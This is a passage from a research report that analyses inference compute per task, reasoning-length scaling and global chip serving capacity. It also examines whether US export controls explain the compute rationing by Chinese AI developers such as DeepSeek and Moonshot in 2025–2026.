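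| Du and colleagues | Tokens per answer, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 2026 | 3.8 times fewer | Same task |
| Artificial Analysis | Tokens per task, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | About 6% fewer | Same task |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Tokens per request, prompt and answer | Late 2023 to late 2025 | At least 2.7 times more | Mixed, probably larger tasks |
| OpenAI, Willison | Daily spending of the median OpenAI researcher | April to August 2026 | About 12 times more | More and larger tasks |

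Increases in compute per query on the same task come mostly from the arrival of reasoning models, customers choosing higher effort, or competition for the top score. Once a model can do a task, later models often do it with far fewer tokens. Gundlach and colleagues' figure is a same-task estimate because the questions and the cost of having humans answer them stay the same. It is the best evidence for inference scaling in Redwood's sense, but it applies only to people who insist on the best available score.

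Figures from real use are different because a request on OpenRouter or a day of use by an OpenAI researcher has no fixed content. Growth in these figures combines longer traces, larger tasks and more tasks. Chip operators have to plan for this combined growth, most of which seems to come from giving models more to do.

### How agents add input

Agents use more compute mainly because their inputs are long. An agent repairing software sends the model its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier steps, and gets back a short command or a few lines of code. Epoch AI models three sizes of request, each with 1,000 tokens of output. The smallest has 8,000 tokens of input, compared with an average of about 6,000 in the OpenRouter data. The middle one has 25,000, about the average for programming agents, and the largest has 128,000, which long programming sessions easily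 exceed.

The total number of tokens can therefore be a misleading measure of compute. At 128,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, more than 99 per cent of the tokens are input, which takes far less chip time per token than output does. Agents also resend mostly the same text at each step, and the chips can usually reuse their earlier work on it from the KV cache. SemiAnalysis notes that this works only if the operator sends each conversation back to the chips that hold its cache, or moves the cache between machines fast enough. Otherwise the chips have to process the whole history again.

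### From tokens to chip time

Epoch AI estimates, after calibrating against real test runs, that a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 generates about 400,000 tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input, or about 5,600 for each of its 72 chips. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer takes 0.18 chip-seconds (one chip-second is one chip working for one second), and a 10,000-token answer takes 1.8. The user waits much longer because each chip serves many users at once. At 35 tokens a second for each user, the slowest speed Epoch treats as acceptable, up to about 160 users share a chip, and the longer answer takes almost five minutes to appear.

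The figure of 1.8 is approximate. It counts ten prompts' worth of processing for the long answer, although the user sent only one prompt, which overstates the compute needed. It also leaves out the long answer's larger KV cache. The 400,000 figure is extrapolated from tests on groups of chips much smaller than a full rack.

Longer contexts matter more than either of these errors. Epoch also gives total output for all 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, for each size of request. Dividing by the number of chips gives the following averages:

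| Input per request | Tokens written per chip per second | Chip-seconds per 1,000 tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | about 5,900 | 0.17 |
| 25,000 tokens | about 1,800 | 0.57 |
| 128,000 tokens | about 150 | 6.8 |

Making the input 16 times as long raises chip time 40-fold. The chips apply the model's weights once to each input token, so this work grows 16-fold. Attention arithmetic grows with the square of the input length, or 256-fold.

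The figure of 6.8 chip-seconds is too high for agents because it assumes an empty cache. If the whole 128,000-token context is already cached, the cache takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. Reading it 1,000 times takes about 0.6 chip-seconds at the rack's rated memory speed, or 1.9 at the 30 per cent of that speed that Epoch found in practice. Speculative decoding would reduce this further. An agent that takes 50 such steps would use roughly 95 chip-seconds with full cache reuse and 340 with none. That is 500 to 1,900 times as much as one short chatbot answer, a far larger increase than the tenfold one from a longer trace. On an H200, which Epoch rates at an eighth of a GB300 for agent work, the time would be several times longer.

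The same conversion shows roughly how much chip time heavy users need. Epoch estimates that Meta's 85,000 employees, who used 60 trillion tokens in a month, averaged about 1 million output tokens each a day. At 25,000 tokens of input per request, that takes about nine and a half minutes of chip time, so one chip could serve around 150 employees. Some of Apple's software engineers are reportedly allowed up to $300 of tokens a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. An engineer who used the full allowance would occupy a chip for nearly four hours. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 short questions a day uses less than four seconds of chip time.

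Tokens from a larger model also take more chip time. GPT-5.5's price per output token is 7.5 times Kimi K2.6's. Epoch guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Kimi's developer sells close to cost. If so, a GPT-5.5 token costs nearly four times as much to produce as a Kimi token, and 1,000 GPT-5.5 tokens would take about 0.7 chip-seconds on the same hardware.

Kimi's answers can still take more chip time than OpenAI's. On the 200 problems that Du and colleagues used, Kimi K2.6 averaged 42,243 tokens, or about 7.6 chip-seconds, and solved 75 per cent. GPT-5.5 at medium effort averaged 4,692 tokens, or about 3.2 chip-seconds on Epoch's guess, and solved 86 per cent. Even if OpenAI made no profit and each of its tokens cost 7.5 times as much to serve as Kimi's, its answers would take slightly less chip time. On Epoch's guess, a Chinese company serving Kimi K2.6 at this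 length would need over twice as much hardware per question as OpenAI if both used the same chips.

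## What longer reasoning buys, and for how many users

A country that keeps its models' answers short saves chip time but loses whatever longer reasoning would have added. That loss depends on how quickly results improve with length and how many users need the improvement.

### Accuracy and the logarithm of compute

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, includes a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME problems against the compute it used to answer them. The points lie close to a straight line, but on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. In symbols,

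accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute per problem)

where b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute buys. On Ord's reading of the chart, b is about 30 points.

On such a line, a given ratio of chips between two countries produces the same gap in points wherever they start. If Country A uses ten times as much compute on each problem as Country B, it scores 30 points higher. With twice as much compute it scores 9 points higher, and with 100 times as much, 60 points higher.

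The line also shows how long an operator short of chips should let its models reason. A fixed stock of chips solves a number of problems proportional to accuracy divided by compute per problem. This ratio peaks where accuracy equals b ÷ ln 10, which is 13 per cent when b is 30 points. Beyond that point, the operator would solve more problems by using extra compute on new ones. This assumes that there are always more problems to solve, that all are worth the same and that wrong answers do no harm. Someone who needs one particular problem solved would want much longer reasoning.

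The line cannot continue past 100 per cent, and o1's gains were much smaller near the top. OpenAI reports that o1 solved 74 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83 per cent, a gain of about 5 points for each tenfold increase in attempts. Using a trained scoring model to pick the best of 1,000 attempts gave 93 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, 64 attempts raised o1's score only from 77.3 to 78 per cent. These results come from repeated attempts rather than longer reasoning, so they need not follow the line in the chart.

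### How far inference can replace training

More than a year before o1, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much extra inference compute a developer needs to make up for using less training compute. They studied several techniques, including running a model many times and keeping the best output. Their estimates depend on the kind of task:

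| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check and attempts that are cheap to repeat | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They had seen the largest exchange only in programming and formal mathematical proofs. OpenAI's results at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, fit this pattern. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

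Each way of substituting inference compute for training compute eventually stops working. For repeated attempts at tasks that take a lot of work to check, Villalobos and Atkinson put the limit at about 28 times more inference compute, which replaces about a tenfold increase in training compute. In the board game Hex, the tradeoff disappeared as programs approached perfect play. Combining several techniques helps less than the sum of their separate effects, because they often work in the same way.

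Ruiloba Portilla checked these estimates against recent models in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. To reach 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but his token counts differ by only 14 times. Both ratios fall within the 2023 range.

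He also found that scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every half-year period he examined, though that number has grown on most tests. Models trained with more compute scored higher at every token budget. A country that trains weaker models can therefore use longer reasoning to make up part of the difference, but not to match the best results.

This exchange makes a chip shortage worse for a country that has to train its own models. In the earlier example, Countries A and B had the same model, so A could solve at most 10 times as many tasks as B, the ratio of their chips. Suppose instead that B trains its model with a tenth of A's compute and needs 14 times as many tokens per task to match A's results. With a tenth of the chips, B could then complete about 1/140 as many tasks. Part of this gap would close because B's model would be smaller. By Villalobos and Atkinson's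 rule of thumb, the compute for one token is close to the square root of the training compute, so each of B's tokens would take about a third as much compute as A's, and the gap would be about 45:1. B avoids the extra loss if it can download or distil a model as good as A's.

Longer reasoning is also a worse substitute for training compute on harder work. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b, which was released the same day and trained with a ninth of the compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. The smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

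### Whether recent gains came from longer reasoning

Reasoning models also gave developers a way to improve results without much more training. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then found the compute that corresponded to o1's score. OpenAI probably used less than 20 per cent more compute to train o1 than it had used for GPT-4o.

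Estimates for other tests and for Anthropic's Claude models also centred on about ten times, though they ranged from 1 to 100 times. Ho and Berg then compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and attributed roughly half of the improvement to training and half to longer reasoning.

Ord argues from the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that longer reasoning accounts for more than half of the gain. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, which gave a straight line on a logarithmic axis. He then measured how far the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he took to be the newer model's starting point, fell below that line. That gap is the gain from training at equal length, and he attributed the rest to writing more.

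| Test | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The two analyses differ partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with its reasoning mode off. Ho and Berg attributed the whole gain with reasoning off to training, while Ord attributed to training only the part that remained when the two models' outputs were the same length.

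Ord's percentages show when the developer uses the compute behind the improvement more clearly than what caused it. He accepts that reinforcement learning teaches a model to use traces up to 30 times as long. Extra compute did little for GPT-4o, which lacked that training. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, the model's AIME score rose only from 9 to 13 per cent. Still, for a country short of chips, the timing matters most. If it had to limit Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to the length of its predecessor's, it would keep 6 of the 34 points gained on MATH level 5.

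The evidence for Ord's claim comes from two models by one company and three tests in mathematics and science, where reasoning helps most. Ho and Berg found essentially no gain on about 10 per cent of the benchmarks for which they could compare reasoning and ordinary models. Reasoning models did barely better than ordinary ones on a test of creative writing and on one that asks where a photograph was taken.

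Ord leaves open whether the pattern holds from one generation of reasoning models to the next. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This seems to support Ord, but the two trends mostly cover different periods. The last non-reasoning model to set a record in its series was GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and companies have since changed their training methods as well as the length of answers.

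Ord's claim describes the move from ordinary models to reasoning models better than it describes progress since 2025. If longer traces had driven the later progress, answers to the same questions should have kept getting longer. Claude Opus 4.7 used about a quarter as many tokens as Opus 4.6 in Du and colleagues' tests, yet it scores a point higher on Epoch's index. GPT-5.6 Sol scores two points higher than GPT-5.5 with slightly fewer tokens per task. Ruiloba Portilla also found that newer models score higher at the same token budget. Gundlach and colleagues' results give Ord some support, because scores on GPQA Diamond improved only half as fast once they held spending constant.

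### ARC-AGI-1 and the price of being early

The best-documented result that depended on very long reasoning comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

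In December 2024 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 puzzles at two settings. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the cheaper setting used 6 attempts and about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, and solved 75.7 per cent. The more expensive setting used 1,024 attempts and 57 million tokens per puzzle, and solved 87.5 per cent. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord compared the text that o3 wrote for a single puzzle to the entire *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and said his ten-year-old could solve such a puzzle in a couple of minutes.

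OpenAI had not set a price for the preview, so ARC Prize estimated the cost and later revised the estimate twice. The first estimate for the cheaper setting was $6,677 for the 400 puzzles in a separate public set, or about $17 each, according to Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model, which raised the estimate to around $200 per puzzle, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported a similar increase for the expensive setting, from about $3,000 to possibly $30,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to the price of o3-pro.

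| Date of estimate | Cheaper setting, per puzzle | Expensive setting, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $17 | about $3,000 |
| March 2025 | about $200 | possibly $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $26 | $4,560 |

Every estimate used the same number of tokens and the same ratio between the settings, with the high-compute setting using about 172 times as much compute as the low-compute one. The extra compute raised o3's score by 11.8 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase, and roughly halved the share of puzzles it failed. An operator with enough compute for one puzzle at the high-compute setting could have attempted 172 at the low-compute setting and solved about 130.

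Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 per cent at 49 cents per puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). In February 2026 its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 98 per cent at 52 cents, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That beat o3's best score, which had cost between about 5,800 and 58,000 times as much per puzzle, depending on the estimate of o3's cost. It was also about a tenth of the $5 or so per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

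Price is an imperfect measure of compute, and the price of solving these puzzles probably fell unusually quickly. Developers had more than a year to train on similar problems, and OpenAI had already trained the o3 preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. In December 2024, ARC Prize noted that a large combination of low-compute entries from its own contest could score 81 per cent on its private set, so groups with few chips were not far behind. But the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, followed a similar course. In March 2025, ARC Prize estimated that o3's cheaper setting would score 4 per cent on it. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 per cent at 96 cents per puzzle, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

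On this evidence, using more compute per task mainly gives a country a result sooner. If the compute needed for a fixed result falls by a factor f each year, a country that can afford only 1/r as much compute per task waits

delay in years = ln r ÷ ln f

If algorithms improve 3.22-fold a year, the MIT estimate, a tenfold disadvantage means a delay of about two years. The price on ARC-AGI-1 fell by almost four factors of ten in 14 months, based on the latest estimate for o3. At that rate, the delay would be only about three and a half months.

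The lead also looks short on Epoch's index. OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models that use more compute on each question. The Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 score 1.8 to 3 points higher than the standard ones, or about six to eleven weeks of progress at the frontier's usual pace. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the true advantage could be smaller. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, reached a score that the best American model had passed a little over four months earlier. That gap reflects differences in training and data as well as chips.

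A lead of a few months can matter a lot for some tasks, such as finding flaws in software before an opponent does. It matters less for services that remain useful for years. The country with more chips also gains a new lead if, as Heim and Huang expect, it moves on to harder tasks.

Ord expects something similar for the most capable systems. In the 80,000 Hours interview he described a system that costs $10,000 an hour to run because its ability comes from inference, but might have cost a dollar an hour if its ability had come from pre-training. Such a system could exist for some time before it affected much of the economy, depending on how fast its cost fell. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that governments could study it in the meantime. A government with few chips could also do this, since it would only need to run the system a few times.

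### A few long runs or millions of short ones

A country short of chips can still concentrate them on a few problems, as Country B could in the earlier example. On one hard problem, a country with a tenth as many chips loses only one step on the logarithmic line. That step raised scores by 30 points on the steep part of the o1 chart and about 5 points on ARC-AGI-1, but it adds nothing once scores have levelled off.

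Even a very long run, such as one at the expensive o3 setting, would need little hardware. If o3's tokens took as much chip time as Kimi K2.6's, 57 million of them would occupy a Blackwell chip for just under three hours, or an H200, which is an eighth as fast, for about 23 hours. A Chinese company renting about 760 H200s, just under the licensing threshold in the November 2026 rule, could run roughly 800 such tasks a day. Running 500 million a day would take about 470 million H200s.

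Mass surveillance, Heim and Huang's example, takes far more compute. Suppose a state intercepts 20 billion messages a day and, like Country B, can produce a trillion tokens a day. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each message would take 20 trillion tokens a day, 20 times its capacity.

But a state does not have to treat every message alike. It could use a tenth of its capacity to have a model write a five-token label for each message, and another fifth to generate 10,000 tokens on one message in a thousand. These figures leave out the compute needed to read the messages, but they suggest that such a state could still monitor its population with a shortage of chips. The monitoring would be cruder, because the state would miss anything in the messages labelled harmless that only careful reasoning could detect.

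Misuse by a small group is close to the opposite case, since the group may need only a few answers. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that matches one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference. That exchange rate is optimistic for most tasks. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that each tenfold saving in training takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, which would mean about 16,000 times more in Ord's example, and he expects scores to level off before a model gets that far.

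Villalobos and Atkinson's condition that attempts be easy to check suggests which kinds of misuse to worry about. An attacker can test an exploit thousands of times on a copy of the target software, so long runs by a weaker model may succeed. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has to test each idea in a laboratory, which is slow and dangerous, and generating more ideas does not help much if there is no way to tell which would work. Restricting chips offers little protection in either case, because the number of runs is small.

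Some high-stakes work needs many long runs, however. A military that wanted to search all of an opponent's software for flaws would need to run a model at length on thousands of programs, and a country with a tenth of the chips would get through a tenth as many. AI research also needs many long runs. Villalobos and Atkinson expected AI companies to speed up their own research with inference-heavy versions of their models that were too expensive to offer to the public. A company with few chips could use such a model for a handful of experiments, while a rival with many more could use it throughout its laboratory.

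## Whether demand for reasoning exceeds serving capacity, in China and elsewhere

The threshold argument applies only where users want more than the available chips can deliver. Researchers have estimated global demand and serving capacity, but the evidence for China is mostly indirect and comes from what companies do when their servers fill up.

### World supply and demand for tokens

In May 2026 Epoch AI extended its model of a single rack to all 3.4 million Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. If every chip ran Kimi K2.6, they could generate about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. This works out to 150,000 to 7 million tokens a month per person on Earth. Epoch expects this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year, in line with the total arithmetic speed of the world's chips.

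Epoch had no direct measure of demand, so it used the number of tokens companies already process. Google reported 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, and the newsletter Exponential View estimated about 5 billion for all providers. Both figures had grown about tenfold in a year. They probably include both input and output tokens. If each request has eight input tokens for every output token, as Epoch assumes for Google, the world total includes about 560 million output tokens a second, which is 3 per cent of what the Blackwell chips could generate at that request length.

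Epoch also estimated how many output tokens programmers might use. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47 per cent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily, which gives about 14 million daily users. If each used as much as the average Meta employee, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second. If each used as much as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers, they would need 4 billion a second.

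If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, demand catches up after

years = ln(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4)

| Input per request | Capacity (output tokens per second) | Shortage begins if demand starts at 200 million | Shortage begins if demand starts at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | after 4.3 years | after 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | after 3.2 years | after about 5 months |
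| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | after about 10 months | already |

Epoch concluded that a compute crunch is probably near, especially for agents, which have the longest inputs. The table shows how much this conclusion depends on the starting point, but it also depends on the growth rates. Epoch's later finding that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year would put each future date about 40 per cent further away.

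Epoch calls its estimates highly uncertain, and some of the uncertainty affects the tenfold figure. A token from a small model counts the same as one that took ten times as much chip time, so if small models generated most of the new tokens, demand for chip time grew less than tenfold. Some of the growth was also a response to falling token prices, whereas the comparison requires growth at a fixed price. The figures for programmers assume that engineers everywhere would use as much as those whose wealthy employers pay for it.

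The capacity figures could be too low or too high. They count only Blackwell chips, which make up about 40 per cent of the world's AI arithmetic capacity, and they assume that the chips never reuse earlier work on a prompt. With full reuse, the figure for the longest requests would rise from 500 million to nearly 2 billion. But the figures also assume that every chip serves users, while the leading American developers use half or more of theirs for research. Serving models larger than Kimi K2.6 would also lower the totals.

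A more basic problem with using processed tokens to measure demand is that the count leaves out requests companies turned away because they lacked chips. Processed tokens can grow faster than capacity for a while if chips had been idle or if models come to need less computing per token, but that growth does not measure unmet demand. Refusals and rising prices are better evidence of it.

### How cheaper tokens raise use

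The previous sections described large yearly falls in the compute a given task needs. Whether such savings relieve a shortage depends on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper. Economists call the extra use a rebound. Suppose the compute per task falls by a factor f and the price falls with it. If the number of tasks people want rises by f raised to the power ε, where ε measures how strongly they respond to price, then

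total compute wanted changes by a factor of f^(ε − 1)

If each task takes a quarter as much compute and ε is 0.5, people want twice as many tasks, and total compute halves. If ε is 1.5, they want eight times as many, and total compute doubles. At ε = 1, the extra use exactly cancels the saving.

Spending gives a rough indication of whether ε is above 1. When prices fall and total spending still rises, use has grown by more than enough to offset the lower prices. Epoch AI (2026) found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, while the price of a given level of ability kept falling. This suggests that ε is above 1, but lower prices were not the only cause. The models also improved, and new abilities bring in customers who would not have bought the old ones at any price. Epoch describes the same two effects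 of efficiency in its May estimate, where better small models replace large ones and new uses become worth paying for.

Rebound in demand weakens the claim that shorter reasoning removes a chip shortage, but the savings still help. In the two-country example, Country B could serve all its users once tasks took 2,000 tokens. If the lower price then tripled the number of tasks people wanted, B would complete as many tasks as before the increase but turn away two-thirds of requests, while Country A served everyone. The gap between the countries would reopen, though B's users would still be better off than they were with long answers.

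### How many chips China has

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, about a third as many. The paper also gives 4.8 million for China, but its components add up to 4.6 million: 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and 1.9 million of Huawei's Ascend processors. The projection was based on expected deliveries, and Washington stopped H20 sales for several months in 2025, so the H20 figure may be too high.

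Chip counts understate the American lead over China for some work. An H20 has 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed. If every A800 and H800 equals an H100, which is generous, and every Ascend chip reaches the 60 per cent of an H100's performance that DeepSeek reportedly got from the 910C, China's stock would have the arithmetic of about 2.2 million H100s. The United States would have 6.5 times as much if its average chip equals one H100. Memory speed is the limit when generating tokens in small batches, and an H20 is slightly faster than an H100 at that work, so the American lead falls to about 3.4 times. Large batches and long contexts would increase it again.

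CSIS argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips for one laboratory to match the leading American ones. That is a sound way to judge training, but serving users depends on the total, provided the chips are in groups large enough to hold the models.

The gap has probably widened since. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. To grow at that rate in 2026, China's stock would need to add the equivalent of about 3.3 million H100s. Washington had approved nearly 900,000 American chips for China by May, but most had not reached the mainland. Huawei aims to ship about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips this year, according to The Tech Portal's *China’s DeepSeek permanently cuts prices of flagship V4-Pro AI model by 75%* (2026), which names no source. Even if all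 the American and Huawei chips arrived and each equalled an H100, they would supply about half of what China needed to keep pace, before counting other Chinese chips. Neither estimate covers the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in, and Epoch found trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

### Rationing by Chinese developers

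DeepSeek ran short of capacity soon after R1 made it famous. Folha de Pernambuco's *DeepSeek limita acesso a modelo de IA por falta de capacidade* reported that in February 2025 the company stopped selling credit for its API, the service software developers use to access its models, and cited a lack of server capacity. Customers could still use credit they had already bought. The halt applied to DeepSeek's ordinary chat model as well as R1, so it does not show that long reasoning in particular caused the shortage.

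DeepSeek launched V4-Pro, a model for reasoning and programming that accepts up to a million tokens of context, in April 2026. It charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for the smaller V4 Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek makes permanent 75% cut in V4-Pro AI model prices* (2026). DeepSeek expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei shipped large numbers of its Ascend 950 systems in the second half of the year. It made a 75 per cent cut permanent in May, but did not disclose whether more Huawei chips were the reason.

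Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later. The company said that demand was nearing the limits of its capacity and that "our GPUs are feeling it", according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). Many users had already noticed that K3 ran slowly. Moonshot also split its subscriptions into one for chat and general work and another for programming, which it expected would help it "match compute more precisely", according to The Indian Express' *China’s Moonshot AI pauses new signups for Kimi K3*. Zhipu AI had limited sign-ups to its coding service the previous winter for similar reasons.

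In August DeepSeek reversed its price cut. It set separate rates for peak hours (9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing) and charged half as much at other times. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Increases Prices For AI Services By Multiple Times* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's aim as "to allocate resources more reasonably". The table gives V4-Pro's prices in yuan per million tokens, with the August rates taken from Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization*.

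| | April launch | After the 75 per cent cut | Peak hours from 17 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input reused from the cache | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.3 |
| New input | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Output | 24 | 6 | 27 |

Compared with April, peak-hour prices fell for new input, rose slightly for output and tripled for reused input. Reused input takes up fast memory, so the change would make sense for a company short of it, although DeepSeek did not give that reason. The change affected customers less than the tripling suggests, because reused input is so cheap. At a 95 per cent reuse rate, the median agent request in the SemiAnalysis tests would cost about 7 per cent more at peak than in April. A short chat with 500 tokens each of input and output would cost the same.

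The latest limits affect DeepSeek's free app and website. ITHome's *算力承压* (2026) reported that on 15 November users began to see notices that the service no longer supported long conversations after seven days of inactivity because of "insufficient compute". Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reported that DeepSeek also cut the maximum length of a single input to about 40,000 characters and set a daily quota, which some users reached in less than two hours. DeepSeek made no announcement, so the notices are its only explanation.

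Blocking users from continuing old conversations probably saves more computation than it seems to, because the operator may have already deleted the KV cache, in which case the chips would have to process the whole history again.

### Other explanations for the rationing

These cases show that Chinese companies have sometimes had too few chips to meet demand, but not that American controls were the cause. In AP (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, agreed that Moonshot lacked the chips to serve the surge, but thought the main reason was that it had not fully anticipated K3's popularity. Any company can run out of capacity in the week after a successful launch. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, put more weight on the controls. He wrote that serving K3 to millions of people would probably take billions of dollars' worth of chips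 and energy, and that China still struggles to make such chips in large numbers. Moonshot's statement did not mention the controls.

Companies with unrestricted access to Nvidia's best chips ration too. Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times, much as DeepSeek did with its prices. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If a company with that budget and no export controls runs short, a shortage at DeepSeek is weak evidence that denying it chips has had an effect. Any company that buys only enough chips for its average demand will also run short at peak hours. DeepSeek's peak lasts seven hours, and it might have idle chips for much of the rest of the day.

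A more serious rival explanation is that Chinese companies may ration because they earn too little from each user to afford more chips, even at world market prices. In October 2026 Epoch reported that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Applied to August's figure, that would be about $10 billion a year for all six, roughly what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter. The Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* attributes part of the difference to vendors attracting customers with free or cheap services.

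However, low revenue may partly result from a lack of chips. Moonshot turned away people who wanted to pay. This could have saved money, because its subscriptions charge a fixed fee and a heavy user of the coding service may cost more than that fee. But if Moonshot had been short of money but not chips, it could have raised the price or charged by the token, and kept the profitable customers. DeepSeek did raise its prices, while also seeking a large amount of new capital and preparing to go public.

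DeepSeek's free users are poor evidence of whether demand for reasoning exceeds serving capacity, because people will want more of a free service than any company can profitably provide. An industry insider told Yicai Global that DeepSeek may need to trade off training, paid services and free chat as its user base grows. On that account, the November limits fell on the customers DeepSeek values least, and a company with ten times the chips might have imposed them too. Before the limits, DeepSeek had no paid plan for people who wanted more.

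Weak demand is a less plausible explanation now than it was in December 2024, when Chris Miller noted reports that AI chips cost less to rent in China than in the United States. At one point in mid-July 2026, Chinese companies made six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, including the top five (Fortune, 2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 33.6 trillion tokens there in the week of 19 to 25 October, nine times as many as the week before, according to CNews' *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей. Старые диалоги отключают, суточный лимит заканчивается моментально* (2026).

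OpenRouter's figures have their own weaknesses. They swing widely, since the nine-fold jump implies that the model processed fewer tokens a week in mid-October than the 7.2 trillion CNews gives for the summer. They also leave out DeepSeek's own app, website and direct customers, and unwire.hk's *傳 DeepSeek 算力告急限流 對話閒置7日不再支援 另設每日限額 易彈繁忙* (2026) cautions that they cannot prove what caused the November limits. Demand for a Chinese model is also not always demand for chips in China, because American and European providers can run a model on their own chips once its weights are published. Moonshot planned to release K3's weights eight days after it stopped taking subscribers, which would let foreign developers use K3 without Moonshot's chips.

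Low chip rents in 2024 and shortages in 2026 could both have occurred without a rise in demand. The scattered, unconnected chips left over from 2023 could have been cheap to rent while large connected groups were scarce. A model as big as K3 runs only on connected chips, so idle isolated ones would not have helped Moonshot.

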